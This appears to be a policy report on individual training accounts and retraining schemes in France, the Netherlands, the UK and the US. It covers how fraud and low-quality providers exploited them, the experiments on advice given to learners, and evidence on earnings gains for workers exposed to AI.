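Workers find it hard to judge training before they buy it. An office clerk comparing two bookkeeping courses can see the price, the length and perhaps some ratings, but she learns how good the teacher is only during the course, and whether employers value the certificate only months later. Most people buy few such courses in their lives, so a bad provider loses little by disappointing them.

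When the state pays for a course, buyers have less reason to compare prices or to refuse to pay much for something they are unsure about, and a provider can gain more from advertising than from better teaching. The French budget directorate told Capus that this had led to many low-quality courses, telephone sales and misappropriated money. Some providers set the price of a course to match the customer's remaining balance, which the Caisse des Dépôts treats as a serious sign of fraud. Others had no employees and bought online modules cheaply, usually in languages or office software, then resold them at much higher prices with little support for the learner.

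According to the OECD, a monitoring exercise two years after the Dutch STAP subsidy began found that prices of eligible courses had risen by about 5 percentage points more than those of comparable courses outside the scheme. The difference ranged from 0 to 15 points across providers. Part of the increase may have covered real costs to providers, because learners had to book before they knew whether they would get the subsidy, and many then cancelled.

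Some Dutch providers also offered trips or gifts to people who signed up, until the government banned this from the fifth round. A few large companies took most of the places in the first six rounds. Three providers had over a third of all participants, and seven others had more than 40%. Large companies can teach well, but when places run out within hours of a round opening, the providers that can advertise most widely have an advantage.

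### What French workers buy

The table shows some of the most popular CPF courses in 2025, from Capus's figures. Course length is the average price divided by the average price per hour.

| Course | Applications | Average price | Price per hour | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving licence | 299,777 | €1,106 | €61 | 18 hours |
| Skills assessment (career review with an adviser) | 92,257 | €2,069 | €105 | 20 hours |
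| Help with getting work experience recognised as a qualification | 36,299 | €1,693 | €85 | 20 hours |
| Lorry driving licence (category C) | 30,071 | €2,222 | €33 | 67 hours |
| English for work (English 360 test) | 26,455 | €2,497 | €65 | 38 hours |
| English (TOEIC test) | 24,186 | €2,212 | €48 | 46 hours |
| Forklift certificate (category 3) | 21,473 | €747 | €32 | 23 hours |
| Excel certificate | 15,733 | €2,387 | €94 | 25 hours |
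| Vocational certificate in beauty care | 12,357 | €1,663 | €12 | 135 hours |

Car licences made up more than a fifth of all applications. Only 17.4% of courses prepared people for a qualification on the main national register, which covers whole occupations. About 44% led to a short certificate on the second register, such as an English test, and 38% led to no professional certificate, mainly driving lessons and skills assessments. Main-register courses are more specialised, so each ranks low in a list like this one, but their combined share is also small.

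They are also the cheapest by the hour. In 2023 they averaged 2,208 euros for more than 250 hours, or less than 9 euros an hour, while the popular English courses cost between 48 and 74 euros an hour. (Capus's text gives 176.50 euros an hour for language courses, which does not fit the prices in his list.) Some of the gap is reasonable, because driving lessons and skills assessments are usually one-to-one, while a long course shares a teacher among a class. That explanation is weaker for online courses in English or Excel.

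Of everyone who enrols, 35% drop out and 7% fail, according to the budget directorate. The pass rate is 91% for safety certificates but only 39% for language and office software courses. Some dropouts may have attended the lessons and learned something but skipped the test. Even so, these figures are discouraging for clerical workers, for whom an office software course is an obvious choice. An Excel course uses up almost five years of credit on average.

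The short vocational certificates are easier to justify. A forklift or fire safety certificate costs little, most people pass, and some employers cannot legally hire workers without one. These courses also lead to physical work, which is much less exposed to language models than office work is.

Supporters of paying for driving licences argue that many jobs are out of reach without one. According to France compétences, parliament opened the account to all types of licence in 2024 to remove obstacles to mobility, especially for young people. Some evidence supports them. In a French labour ministry survey, 20% of people who had used the account for a licence or a skills assessment said it had helped them find a new job. Among everyone who finished a CPF course in November 2021, 15% said their course had helped them find work.

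But many users wanted a licence for other reasons. Among those who gave personal motives, 71% mentioned everyday activities and 49% mentioned leisure. People in densely populated areas were ten times as likely to use their account for a licence as people in rural areas, where a car matters most for getting to work. Since 2026 the account has paid for car and motorcycle licences only for jobseekers and for people whose employer or another funder contributes at least 100 euros. That rule probably removes many purchases unrelated to work. It also excludes a secretary who expects to lose her job and needs to drive to look for work farther from home, unless she can find a co-funder.

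### Fraud in the United Kingdom and France

The British accounts of 2000–01 failed mainly because nobody checked the providers. The government paid the first million users £150 towards a course if they put in at least £25, and later courses came with a discount of 20%, or 80% for basic computing and mathematics. The National Audit Office (2002), in *Individual Learning Accounts*, found that the education department had decided against quality checks because it wanted to attract new, small providers. A company needed little more than public liability insurance to register. By November 2001 there were 8,910 registered providers, some with no experience of publicly funded training.

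To get paid, a provider entered the learner's account number and confirmed that the course had begun. Capita, the contractor that ran the system, had no duty to check that the learner existed or that the course was eligible. The department did not receive reports of unusual activity, so it did not know that 13 providers had each registered more than 10,000 accounts. According to the National Audit Office, a few providers then searched the account database for unused accounts. In November 2001 the department learned that someone was offering account numbers for sale, and it closed the scheme at once on police advice. By then it had cost £273 million, against a budget of £199 million.

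According to the National Audit Office's *Department for Education and Skills Resource Account 2001-02*, fraudulent and other irregular payments probably came to about £97 million, of which up to £67 million involved fraud and serious irregularities. That would mean just over a third of the money was misspent. Early complaints exaggerated the problem somewhat. Government research reported by Hook (2002), in *‘Fraud’ is traced to confusion*, showed that some people who thought their money had been stolen had spent it themselves without realising.

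Fraud against the French CPF takes three main forms, according to Capus:

- Account holders collude with providers. They sign up for a fake or ineligible course and get part of the money back as cash, gift vouchers or goods.
- Criminals steal identities, through phishing or by buying leaked login details, and spend other people's balances on courses that nobody attends. Some also pose as legitimate training companies.
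- Providers give real lessons that do not qualify for public money, for example because they have no authorisation to prepare people for the certificate, or charge far more than the lessons cost.

Estimates of the losses range from 43 million to 250 million euros a year. The lower figure is the value of suspected fraud reported in 2021 to Tracfin, France's financial intelligence unit, up from 7.8 million in 2020. It excludes unreported fraud. The higher figure is roughly the fall in CPF spending between 2022 and 2023, after the first serious controls began. It treats the whole fall as fraud, although a ban on cold calling also reduced sales of genuine courses. Even the higher figure is about an eighth of annual spending, much less than the British scheme lost. Neither estimate includes the cost of lawful courses that taught people very little.

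Singapore already vetted both providers and courses before it introduced its SkillsFuture Credit, but it still had to deal with false claims in 2017.

### Repairs and their side effects

The French government was slow to respond. Antoine Foucher, the labour minister's chief of staff at the time of the 2018 reform, told Capus that officials had expected some fraud as an unavoidable result of opening up the market. Since October 2022 users have had to log in with a secure digital identity, and a law passed that December banned providers from canvassing account holders by phone or online. The Caisse des Dépôts now checks every provider before listing it and accepts only about 30% of applications.

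The number of listed providers fell from 20,373 in early 2022 to 14,113 at the end of 2025, but most of those that left were not removed for fraud. Capus attributes about 4,000 departures to the expiry of certificates that the providers taught, and almost 2,000 to Qualiopi, a new quality certification. The Caisse also removed inactive providers in 2024, and it delisted 237 providers for fraud in 2025.

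Qualiopi certification has been compulsory for most providers that receive public money since 2022. Its auditors check things such as the information given to customers, staff qualifications and complaint handling. They certify a provider's procedures rather than its teaching, and each provider chooses its own auditor from a list of accredited bodies, so a company with good paperwork and weak courses could pass. In 2025 the Caisse began auditing the courses themselves, in a random sample of about 1,000 providers a year. At that rate, a typical provider would be audited about once every 14 years. According to the OECD, providers that do badly in a remote check get a visit, and the inspectors interview learners.

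Fraudsters have adapted to each change. Collusion between account holders and providers grew once the secure login made identity theft harder. Some providers now sell language trips abroad and use foreign subcontractors without the quality certificate. An advertisement in the Paris metro invited people to pay for their holidays with their CPF. The consumer protection agency received a complaint but has no power to suspend payments, so it passed the case to the Caisse. Some fraudulent companies have moved on to apprenticeship subsidies.

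Other safeguards put honest providers and learners at risk. France pays providers in proportion to the hours a learner attends, and Lithuania pays nothing if the learner drops out. Both rules make fake courses less profitable, but an honest provider also loses money when a learner falls ill or finds a job. The Lithuanian rule gives providers a reason to avoid people who seem likely to struggle. Under a French law of June 2026, learners must sit the final exam or repay the cost of the course. This should reduce dropout, but it may also put off people who did badly at school and doubt they would pass.

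The same law requires the government to publish the number of candidates and the pass rate for each certificate. Buyers will be able to see that few people pass a particular English test, but they may still be unable to compare two schools that prepare people for it. Singapore and the Czech Republic rely more on learners' ratings. Singapore can remove a course with poor ratings or too few responses, and Czech inspectors visit courses that score one or two out of five. Ratings can expose absent teachers and chaotic organisation, but learners usually give them before they know whether the course will help them at work.

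The Dutch government let some providers qualify through recognition from industry or professional associations, and later found that some of their courses fell short of the required standards. It then limited each course to 300 subsidised places, which spread the money more widely but also restricted good courses that were popular.

France's 2026 price ceilings have the most serious side effects for people who want to change occupation. The 1,500-euro limit for short certificates is slightly below their average price of 1,615 euros and is the same for every subject and length. It works well against overpriced English and Excel courses, but it also affects longer vocational courses. A course in installing solar panels lasts 80 hours and costs 3,900 euros on average, or about 49 euros an hour, almost the same hourly price as preparation for the TOEIC English test. Without a co-funder, a worker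 would have to pay 2,400 euros for the solar course and about 700 for the TOEIC course. The limit therefore penalises long courses as much as overpriced ones, and training organisations fear that it will favour cheap courses over good ones.

The budget directorate also expects providers to split courses to get around the ceiling. If a provider sold a 3,000-euro course as two 1,500-euro courses, the buyer would pay the flat co-payment twice instead of about 1,500 euros. There is no evidence yet of how often this happens. The ceilings on short certificates and skills assessments should save about 410 million euros in a full year. Capus recommends keeping them for now, but he thinks the government should give priority to regulating the courses on offer, which would improve their quality.

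### How much should advisers steer the choice?

In the United States, workers with a WIOA training account must choose from their state's list of eligible providers. Jacobs and Canedy, citing work by the economist David Deming, report that the system offers more than 75,000 programmes without comparable data on their results. An adviser might help people choose, and a large US Department of Labor experiment tested how much guidance to give.

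Between December 2001 and March 2004, eight local areas, including Atlanta, Phoenix and Charlotte, assigned 7,920 people who qualified for training to one of three approaches at random. Their average age was 41, and about two thirds were displaced workers. Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano (2011), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Individual Training Accounts*, describe the approaches as follows:

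- Under Structured Choice, counsellors were supposed to steer people towards courses with a high return and could reject a poor choice. They could adjust the size of the award to the course, up to a high limit.
- Under Guided Choice, people had to attend some counselling but made the final decision themselves. Everyone received the same modest award. This was closest to what most local offices already did.
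- Under Maximum Choice, people received the same modest award and only had to attend an introductory session. Counselling was optional.

The table shows the results six to eight years later, mostly from surveys.

| Result | Structured Choice | Guided Choice | Maximum Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in any training | 73% | 71% | Over 75% |
| Completed a programme | 62% | 58% | 64% |
| Earned a certificate or degree | 57% | 53% | 59% |
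| Worked in the occupation they trained for | About a third | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| Earnings per quarter in the last two years | About $7,200 | Over $500 less than Structured Choice | Not significantly different from either |

The training percentages cover everyone in each group, including people who never trained. Among those who trained, about three quarters earned a certificate or degree, compared with the 57% of French enrolments that end in a pass. The comparison is inexact because the American figure is a share of trainees rather than enrolments, and the Americans had to show that they needed training before entering the experiment.

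Structured Choice did not work as planned. Counsellors rarely rejected a choice, because they thought people would be less committed to a course they had not picked. They also considered much of the job market information unreliable or out of date, so they did not trust themselves to say which courses would pay off. Instead of limiting awards to the best courses, they mostly gave people enough money for the course they wanted. Awards under Structured Choice were about $1,800 higher on average.

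Perez-Johnson and colleagues therefore attribute the higher earnings mainly to the larger awards, which let people take more expensive courses. The experiment had no group that received larger awards without compulsory counselling, so the counselling may also have helped. It also had no group without access to training, so it compares ways of running the accounts and does not measure the value of the training itself.

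Replacing Guided Choice with Structured Choice has an estimated benefit to society of about $46,600 per person, for an extra cost of around $1,200. Most of that benefit depends on assuming that the earnings gap would last until people retired at 62. The gap comes from a survey that 69% of the selected participants answered. A smaller benefit would still justify the cost, but with a fixed budget, larger awards would mean that fewer people could train.

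Removing compulsory counselling did not lead people to make worse choices. Those under Maximum Choice were no more likely to train for low-paid or high-turnover jobs, and only 4% asked for counselling. Many had already decided what to study. Compulsory counselling also put people off, as 59% of the Guided Choice group received a training account, compared with 66% under Maximum Choice. Most of the difference arose before the introductory session, so the prospect of more meetings seems to have mattered more than the meetings themselves. However, everyone had received about five hours of counselling before entering the experiment. The results are therefore weak evidence about a system like France's, where people can buy a course without speaking to anybody.

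Guidance also did not change which occupations people trained for. Computing, healthcare support and office work were among the most popular under all three approaches. A counsellor in 2002 could not have known that computing and office work would become highly exposed to AI.

The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the French ceilings, since the Americans who could afford more expensive courses had higher earnings years later. But they spent the money on courses from approved lists, after hours of contact with public staff. Without such checks, a higher limit in France would also give more money to providers who charge as much as the account will cover.

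## What publicly funded training does for earnings and occupation

The American experiment with training accounts compared different ways of running them, so it could not show whether training itself raised pay. Randomised trials that offer places to only some applicants can show this, and on average they find small gains of roughly $1,000 a year per person offered a place. Trainees from jobs with high AI exposure seem to gain much more, about $3,000 a quarter in recent years. That estimate comes from a matched comparison and is probably too high, though it fits other evidence that workers gain most when they move to a different kind of work.

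### Average gains in randomised trials

In August 2026 Anthropic published a review of the evidence on retraining by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, the company economist who co-wrote the study of observed exposure. Their meta-analysis averaged the results of 56 randomised trials in the United States. Offering someone training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person offered it. The government recovered more than half of its spending through extra taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

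Work Shift reported smaller gains from the same review, about 2 points and $800 a year. The two summaries probably cover different periods, because the effect fades. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an article on an automated news site, the review found that programmes consisting mainly of training raised employment by 2.8 points in the second year but only 1.7 points in years three to five.

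The gains from training are small compared with what a layoff can cost. If an office clerk loses a $40,000 job and finds another at $35,000, a gain of $800 to $1,000 makes up for 16% to 20% of the loss. The gains also fade, which explains why the programmes only break even. If a worker earned a steady extra $1,000 a year, the total would match the $13,000 cost after 13 years and then keep growing. The Stochastic Parrot estimates the lifetime gain at $14,146 per person, after discounting later earnings because money is worth less the longer people wait for it.

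The trials mostly covered young people and jobseekers on low incomes, who trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide, IT support technician or welder. Roodman and Massenkoff left out apprenticeships and community colleges. Results varied widely between programmes. Job Corps, a large federal scheme for young people, had essentially no effect, while a few sector programmes, which train people for one field together with its employers, raised pay by several times the average gain.

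Anthropic has a stake in the subject, since its products may displace workers, and its model Claude extracted the data from the trials. But Roodman and Massenkoff conclude in the review that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, which is hardly reassuring for Anthropic.

The US government has also run a trial of its own system under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the law that WIOA replaced. Researchers randomly gave some job centre clients access to all services, including money for training, and limited others to counselling or basic help with finding work. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Job Training Fails Again* stresses that the households of displaced workers with full access earned several thousand dollars less than those with limited access. Many people also did not expect their training to lead to the occupation they had chosen.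 Similarly, only a quarter to a third of the trainees with accounts ended up in the occupation they had trained for.

Heritage, a conservative think tank that has long criticised federal training, picked one of the worst results. Household earnings also depend on what other family members earn. People in the other groups could still train with their own money or a student grant, so the trial measured the effect of adding WIA money, which is smaller than the effect of training. The trial still provides no evidence that the extra money helped displaced workers.

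Economists reached a similar conclusion without a lottery by comparing trainees with other WIA participants in two states. Trainees in the general adult stream had clear gains in employment and earnings over the next three years, but displaced workers did not. A laid-off secretary or accountant would most likely enter the displaced worker stream.

As in the voucher trials, these averages include people who got an offer but never started a course. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70 of every 100 people with an offer train, and 30 of every 100 in the control group find a course elsewhere. The offer then adds 40 trainees per 100 people. If they account for the whole average gain of $1,000, they gain an average of $2,500 a year each. This is the fairer figure to compare with studies that look only at trainees.

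### Earnings lost during the course

People on a course have less time to look for work and may turn down jobs in order to finish, so their earnings usually fall at first. Economists call this the lock-in effect. If a clerk who could have found a similar job in April studies until October, she loses six months' pay, even if the course is free.

A 2018 meta-analysis by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber covers more than 200 evaluations of programmes for unemployed people, including training, job search help and subsidised jobs. On average, these programmes had almost no effect in the short run and a positive effect two to three years after they ended. Training follows this pattern especially closely because a course first keeps people out of work, whereas job search help can work within weeks. A study that stops after a year can therefore make useful training look ineffective.

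The fading effects in Roodman and Massenkoff's review don't necessarily contradict this. Most of the courses in their trials took about six months, so by the second year most trainees had finished and had some time to find work. After that, people without training may gradually catch up. The gain from a short course would then be largest in about the second year, and an evaluation at ten months would be too early to measure it.

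Longer study takes more time to pay off. Far more American adults study at a college than train through WIOA. In autumn 2017, 4.5 million undergraduates were 25 or over, while WIOA provides around 200,000 training vouchers a year. Few studies look at the unemployed people among these students, who tend to be older and more experienced than the rest. In a matched comparison of unemployed workers in Ohio, those who enrolled in college earned less for about two years than similar workers who did not enroll, but about 6% more three to four years after enrolling. Most of the gain went to people who changed industry, especially those who moved into healthcare.

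The earnings gain from training may come too late for a worker close to retirement. The lock-in effect also favors people with savings, who can afford to wait for the gain.

### Large gains for trainees from exposed jobs

Hyman and colleagues, who found that WIOA trains exposed workers roughly in proportion to their share of unemployed people, also measured what the training did for them. They compared each trainee with a similar person who had asked for help at a job centre but received only job search assistance.

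The August 2025 version of the study paired people who left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by AI exposure. Within those groups, it matched people as closely as possible on age, sex, race, education, income status, location and a few other traits. A receptionist who trained as a medical assistant might be paired with a receptionist of about the same age in a nearby state. The estimated return to training is the difference between their earnings in the three quarters after they left the programme.

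In that version, trainees from highly exposed jobs earned an estimated $1,470 more a quarter, in 2010 dollars, than similar people without training, a gain of about 14%. Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. Trainees who aimed for AI-intensive occupations gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than highly exposed trainees as a whole.

Hyman and colleagues have since added data for 2024 and revised their account. In the newest version, returns for highly exposed trainees are about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24. The figures in an intermediate revision were almost the same, $900 and $2,900, so the rise does not depend on the latest changes.

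Hyman and colleagues have changed their explanation of the gains more than their estimates. In 2025 they reported that gains in both groups came mostly from the most recent years, when employers struggled to fill jobs. They suggested that a training certificate is worth more when firms have to consider applicants they would normally reject. Now they find that trainees from less exposed jobs had high returns throughout. They attribute the rise in returns among exposed trainees mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI.

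These explanations are compatible, because an exposed worker can move into nursing or truck driving more easily when hospitals and haulage firms are short of staff. The move is unlikely to have raised earnings by protecting people from AI, since language models had affected few jobs before 2023. The new jobs may simply have been in demand, in which case a similar course could raise earnings much less in a year when many displaced workers compete for the same vacancies.

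Card, Kluve and Weber found some evidence that programmes for unemployed people work better in a weak labour market. Employers can be choosier in a recession, so a qualification might help an applicant stand out. This finding does not settle what would happen if AI cut demand for office workers while other employers kept hiring.

### Reasons to doubt a gain of $3,000 a quarter

A return of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, almost five times the $2,500 for each additional trainee in the earlier example. The 2025 average, about $5,900 a year in 2010 dollars, is still more than twice the $2,500. Selection probably explains a lot of the difference, but some of it could be real, because the trials go back to 1973 and cover many young people with little work experience.

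People who choose to train may differ from those who don't, which Brookings calls the key problem in research on retraining. Hyman and colleagues argue that chance plays some part in who gets training because caseworkers make the decision. But caseworkers are supposed to pick people who are likely to benefit, and someone who persuades a caseworker to approve a course may be more determined than someone who only wanted job listings.

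The best evidence in the study's favour is that trainees and their matches had similar earnings in the three quarters before the programme, even though Hyman and colleagues did not match people on past earnings. This suggests that the groups were alike in ways the records do not cover. It also makes it less likely that the estimated effect of training includes a recovery in earnings that would have happened anyway. People often enter training after a temporary fall in pay, known as the Ashenfelter dip, which would partly reverse without training. If both groups had the same dip, the comparison cancels it out.

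The one remaining difference was that trainees were more likely to have some work when they entered. This is partly because the rules let people in the adult stream work part-time while they train. But a person who already has a job may also find the next one more easily.

The main analysis leaves out trainees who did not find work again, but Hyman and colleagues report almost the same returns when they include them. The effect of relying on records with occupation codes is harder to test. The 2025 analysis includes only 108,215 of the more than 1.6 million training periods in the data.

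The estimated return also counts earnings only after the course ends, so it leaves out the lock-in effect, the pay trainees lose while still in the programme. Trainees stayed in the programme one to two quarters longer than their matches and had earned about $44,000 a year beforehand, or $11,000 a quarter. If they could have gone straight back to similar pay, each extra quarter would have cost them $11,000. At a gain of $1,470 a quarter, they would need nearly two years to make up for one lost quarter and almost four for two. At $3,000 a quarter, they would need one to two years. Many unemployed people would not have found such a job at once, so the real cost is lower, but the earnings data cover only three quarters after the course, too short a period to show whether the gains last long enough to cover it.

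### Where participants end up

In May 2026, Jacobs and Canedy concluded from WIOA records that participants rarely moved to work that machines are less likely to take over. Among participants with enough data, 27% stayed in the same occupation and 45% returned to the same industry.

Read the other way round, nearly three quarters changed occupation and more than half changed industry. But Jacobs and Canedy wanted to know whether the new job was better, so they built an index from three changes between the job before and the job after:

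index = 0.5 × change in pay + 0.25 × improvement in routine mental tasks + 0.25 × improvement in routine manual tasks

Each change ranges from −1 to 1, and a fall in routine work counts as an improvement. A worker who returns to an identical job at the same pay scores 0, but one who does the same work for higher pay scores above 0, so a positive score does not necessarily mean safer work.

Among participants who trained, 61% scored above zero, compared with 58% of those who did not. Pay was the main reason. After adjusting for inflation, about 76% of trainees earned more than before, while 39% moved to a job with less routine mental work and 29% to one with less routine manual work. About 22% of participants who did not train moved to less routine work. The increase from 22% to 39% is substantial, though Jacobs and Canedy call it slight and most trainees did not make such a move.

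Much of the rise in pay may have happened without the training. Trainees started with much lower pay than other participants, so they had more room to improve, and some were probably recovering from a temporary fall in pay. Jacobs and Canedy therefore do not claim that training caused the gains. A US government figure that 70% of recent participants had a job within a year doesn't show the effect of training either, because it has no comparison group.

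Trainees' new occupations were quite different from their old ones. Truck driving became the most common, with 16.1% of trainees, followed by registered nursing (5.2%) and licensed practical nursing (4.8%). Another 3.1% became medical assistants. The share working as customer service representatives, previously the most common occupation, fell from 4.2% to 3.2%, and the share working in restaurants and bars fell from 8.9% to 5.7%.

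Language models can do less of a nurse's or truck driver's job than a customer service representative's, because nurses and truck drivers do much physical work. But less exposed jobs are not always secure or well paid. McKinsey's forecast of job losses includes truck drivers, because it also counts other kinds of automation. Jacobs and Canedy cite David Deming's estimate that about 40% of participants go into low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, with little prospect of advancement. A secretary who becomes a nursing assistant might be safer from AI but earn less.

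### Why the two studies disagree

| | Hyman and colleagues | Jacobs and Canedy |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Trainees, grouped by the exposure of their previous job | All participants, only about 5% of whom trained |
| Comparison | Similar people who received only job search help | The same person's job and pay before the programme |
| Measure of risk | AI exposure | Routine tasks |
| Records with the necessary occupation codes | 22% of training periods | About 1% of all records |
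| Earnings after the programme | Three quarters | Up to four quarters |
| Main finding | About $3,000 a quarter more in 2022–24 for highly exposed trainees | 27% in the same occupation, 45% in the same industry |

The comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. Because so few participants train, participation as a whole can have little effect on people's jobs even if training has a large one. The 27% and 45% figures combine trainees with other participants. Trainees make up about a third of the usable records because their records are much more likely to include the necessary codes. The other two thirds come from people who mostly got help looking for work. Hyman and colleagues studied only trainees and found that a small share of them stayed in the same detailed occupation.

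The comparison groups can also explain why the trends run in opposite directions. Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65% in 2020 to 50% in 2022 and 48% in 2023, while Hyman and colleagues found that returns rose. High inflation in 2022 and 2023 reduced many people's real wages, which lowers a score based on their own past pay. The return to training instead compares trainees with similar people. If prices and a trainee's pay both rise by 8%, the trainee has gained nothing by the first measure, but has gained a lot by the second if the matched person's pay did not rise.

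Both samples may have better outcomes than average. Jacobs and Canedy think that the local boards with complete records probably run better programmes or have stronger job markets. The samples also include only people with earnings after the programme, which leaves out those who dropped out of work, so the true share of good outcomes is almost certainly lower.

The measures of risk differ most for office workers. Routine tasks, such as entering invoices or sorting post, follow clear rules, and computers took over many of them before language models existed. Hyman and colleagues found that older AI exposure scores track routine mental work, while scores for language models track both routine and non-routine mental work. A worker can therefore move to work that is less routine but more exposed to AI. For example, an office clerk who becomes a web developer goes from 50% to 64% on the exposure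 scores given earlier. Jacobs and Canedy would count this as a success because the new work is less routine, while Hyman and colleagues would count it as a move to work more exposed to AI.

Jacobs and Canedy recognise this problem and give three reasons for using routine tasks. Exposure scores do not show whether AI replaces workers or helps them. High exposure is concentrated in well-paid fields where WIOA rarely places people. And AI had hardly affected jobs before 2023, so ordinary software was a greater threat to workers in those years. These are good reasons for a study of the past, but language model exposure is more relevant to a clerk choosing a course now. For that clerk, the moves that Hyman and colleagues found matter more than the small change in routine work.

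The older exposure score that Hyman and colleagues mainly used puts cashiers in the top fifth, though language models can do little of a cashier's work. In the 2025 version, "highly exposed" meant any occupation above the median, a far broader group than the most exposed quarter used in most recent studies. Some of the gain for "AI-exposed" trainees therefore went to shop workers who became drivers or care workers. It would help to see the returns for secretaries and office clerks alone.

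### Workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lost jobs or income to imports or offshoring, is a closer precedent for a sudden loss of demand. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) draws on it for guidance on AI. The programme offered training along with income support, relocation allowances and job-search help, so it covered some of the earnings people lose while they study.

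Benjamin Hyman, the lead researcher on the WIOA study, found in earlier work that Trade Adjustment Assistance raised workers' earnings, though many regard the programme as a failure. Government investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved more cases than others. Because investigators were assigned almost at random, Hyman could compare workers who qualified thanks to a lenient investigator with similar workers who did not qualify. Ten years later, those who qualified had earned about $50,000 more in total, because they were more likely to be working and earned more when they worked. The yearly gain had shrunk to almost nothing by the end of the decade.

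Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to the training, not the payments. But workers received both, and the payments gave them time to finish the training, so the result is better evidence for training with income support than for a training voucher alone. Jacobs and Canedy note that the programme's training effects can take years to appear, and their own one-year window would miss these later effects. They also cite more recent work, which found that the programme's wage insurance helped people return to work sooner.

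Similar evidence comes from Denmark, where unemployed people get a caseworker more or less by chance, and some caseworkers send more people on courses than others. The Rockwool Foundation's *Classroom training assists jobseekers exposed to globalisation to find their way back* reports that classroom training helped jobseekers whose work was exposed to foreign competition return to employment. These people tend to lose more when they are laid off, and the training helped partly by getting them into other occupations. Unemployed Danes have much better income support than unemployed Americans, so a similar course might do less for an American clerk.

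According to Work Shift, Roodman and Massenkoff consider the evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance limited, but think a version of it may be worth offering to people who can show they lost their jobs because of AI. This would be difficult to prove, because a firm that uses AI may just stop replacing the clerks who leave, whereas there is a clear record when a factory closes and moves abroad.

### How closely the trainees resemble exposed professionals

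The people in these studies most resemble clerical and customer service workers. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks are among the most common trainees from highly exposed jobs in the WIOA data. Jacobs and Canedy find that the share of participants with positive outcomes falls from 65% for those in their early twenties to 50% for those aged 55 to 59 and 47% for those aged 60 to 64. These figures cover all participants, most of whom did not train, but they suggest that a secretary in her late fifties would gain less than average.

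Few trainees resemble programmers or financial analysts. Hyman and colleagues (2025) ranked groups of occupations by how well their former workers moved into better-paid work with more AI content. Legal occupations came first, and computing and mathematics ranked near the top. But the largest legal occupation in the data was paralegal, and these workers had sought help at a public job centre. Hyman and colleagues say future research should look more closely at white-collar jobs.

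Jacobs and Canedy's results are less encouraging for professionals. Participants with more education were less likely to improve their position, and the share with a positive outcome was 46% in New York and 67% in Alabama. Jacobs and Canedy suspect a ceiling effect, since people with low pay can easily find a job that pays more, while a laid-off analyst may struggle to match a high salary. The lower rate doesn't show that training works worse for graduates, but it suggests that the large gains of low-paid trainees are a poor guide to what graduates can expect.

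Some exposed professionals may get training without any public scheme. The Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that found many firms adopting AI were retraining staff instead of laying them off. None of the estimates above measures the effect of this employer training, and workers lose access to it when they lose their jobs.

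Professionals who lose their jobs are likely to need longer courses than those in the trials. Work Shift reports the review's warning that skilled professionals may need years of retraining to recover their previous incomes. A proposal from The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings, makes a similar case for people who lose a long-held job. Their earnings losses tend to last, and longer courses can have high returns for those with enough schooling to cope with them, but public programmes mostly do not pay for them. A six-month course is therefore a poor test of what retraining could do for an accountant whose field is shrinking. There is little evidence yet on the two- or three-year courses that might replace a professional salary.

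## Sector programmes and the applicants they admit

A few sector programmes have raised earnings far more than ordinary job training. In the largest trial, young adults offered a place in Year Up earned 30% more than the control group in the seventh year. But the strongest programmes admit only about one in five applicants, and attempts to copy them have often failed.

### From application to job

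Per Scholas is a non-profit that began in the Bronx, New York City, and trains unemployed and low-paid adults for information technology (IT) jobs. Applicants need a high school diploma or equivalent, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). In the first trial of the programme, they also had to read and do maths at the level of a US tenth-grader, aged 15 or 16. Staff look for people who are likely to finish the course and do well in IT, but turn away anyone who could easily find an IT job without the training. Applicants also have to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably filters out the less motivated.

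The course takes 15 weeks and prepares people for A+, an industry certificate in repairing computers and fixing network problems. It also covers job applications and interviews. Local employers help shape the curriculum and take part in mock interviews. Staff then help graduates find work, for example as help-desk technicians. In the version tested from 2011, staff also stayed in touch with graduates, advised them on promotion and helped those who lost a job find another. A training voucher usually pays only for the course.

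Employers play a larger part in Year Up, which takes people aged 18 to 24 who have finished high school and are neither studying nor working full-time. Participants spend six months in class, learning IT or financial operations along with professional skills such as writing and presenting, and then six months as interns, often at large companies. They receive a stipend of about $150 a week during classes and $220 during the internship.

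Year Up costs $28,290 per person, of which employers pay $16,700 in fees for the interns. The remaining $11,600 is slightly less than the cost of an average training programme. *Building Back Better Opportunities for Young Adults and Businesses* (2021), by Abt Global, the firm that evaluated Year Up, argues that the fees give companies a reason to help interns succeed.

### What the trials found

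| Trial | People | Cost per person | Gain in yearly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | 2,544 in eight cities | $28,290 | 30% in year 7 |
| Per Scholas, from 2003 | 443 in the Bronx | n/a | 32% in year 2 |
| Per Scholas, from 2011 | 700 in the Bronx | $5,754 | 15% in year 8; 5% in year 10, which could be chance |
| Project QUEST | A few hundred in San Antonio | About $10,500, plus college costs | 15% in year 11 |
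| WorkAdvance (four providers, including Per Scholas from 2011) | Over 2,500 in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma | $5,200–6,700 | 12% in year 6 |

The Year Up group earned $35,589 in the seventh year, $8,251 more than the control group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up's Original Model* (2026). The gain showed no sign of fading and was sizable in seven of the eight cities. About 75% of each group had a job by then, so the programme raised earnings by getting people into better-paid work.

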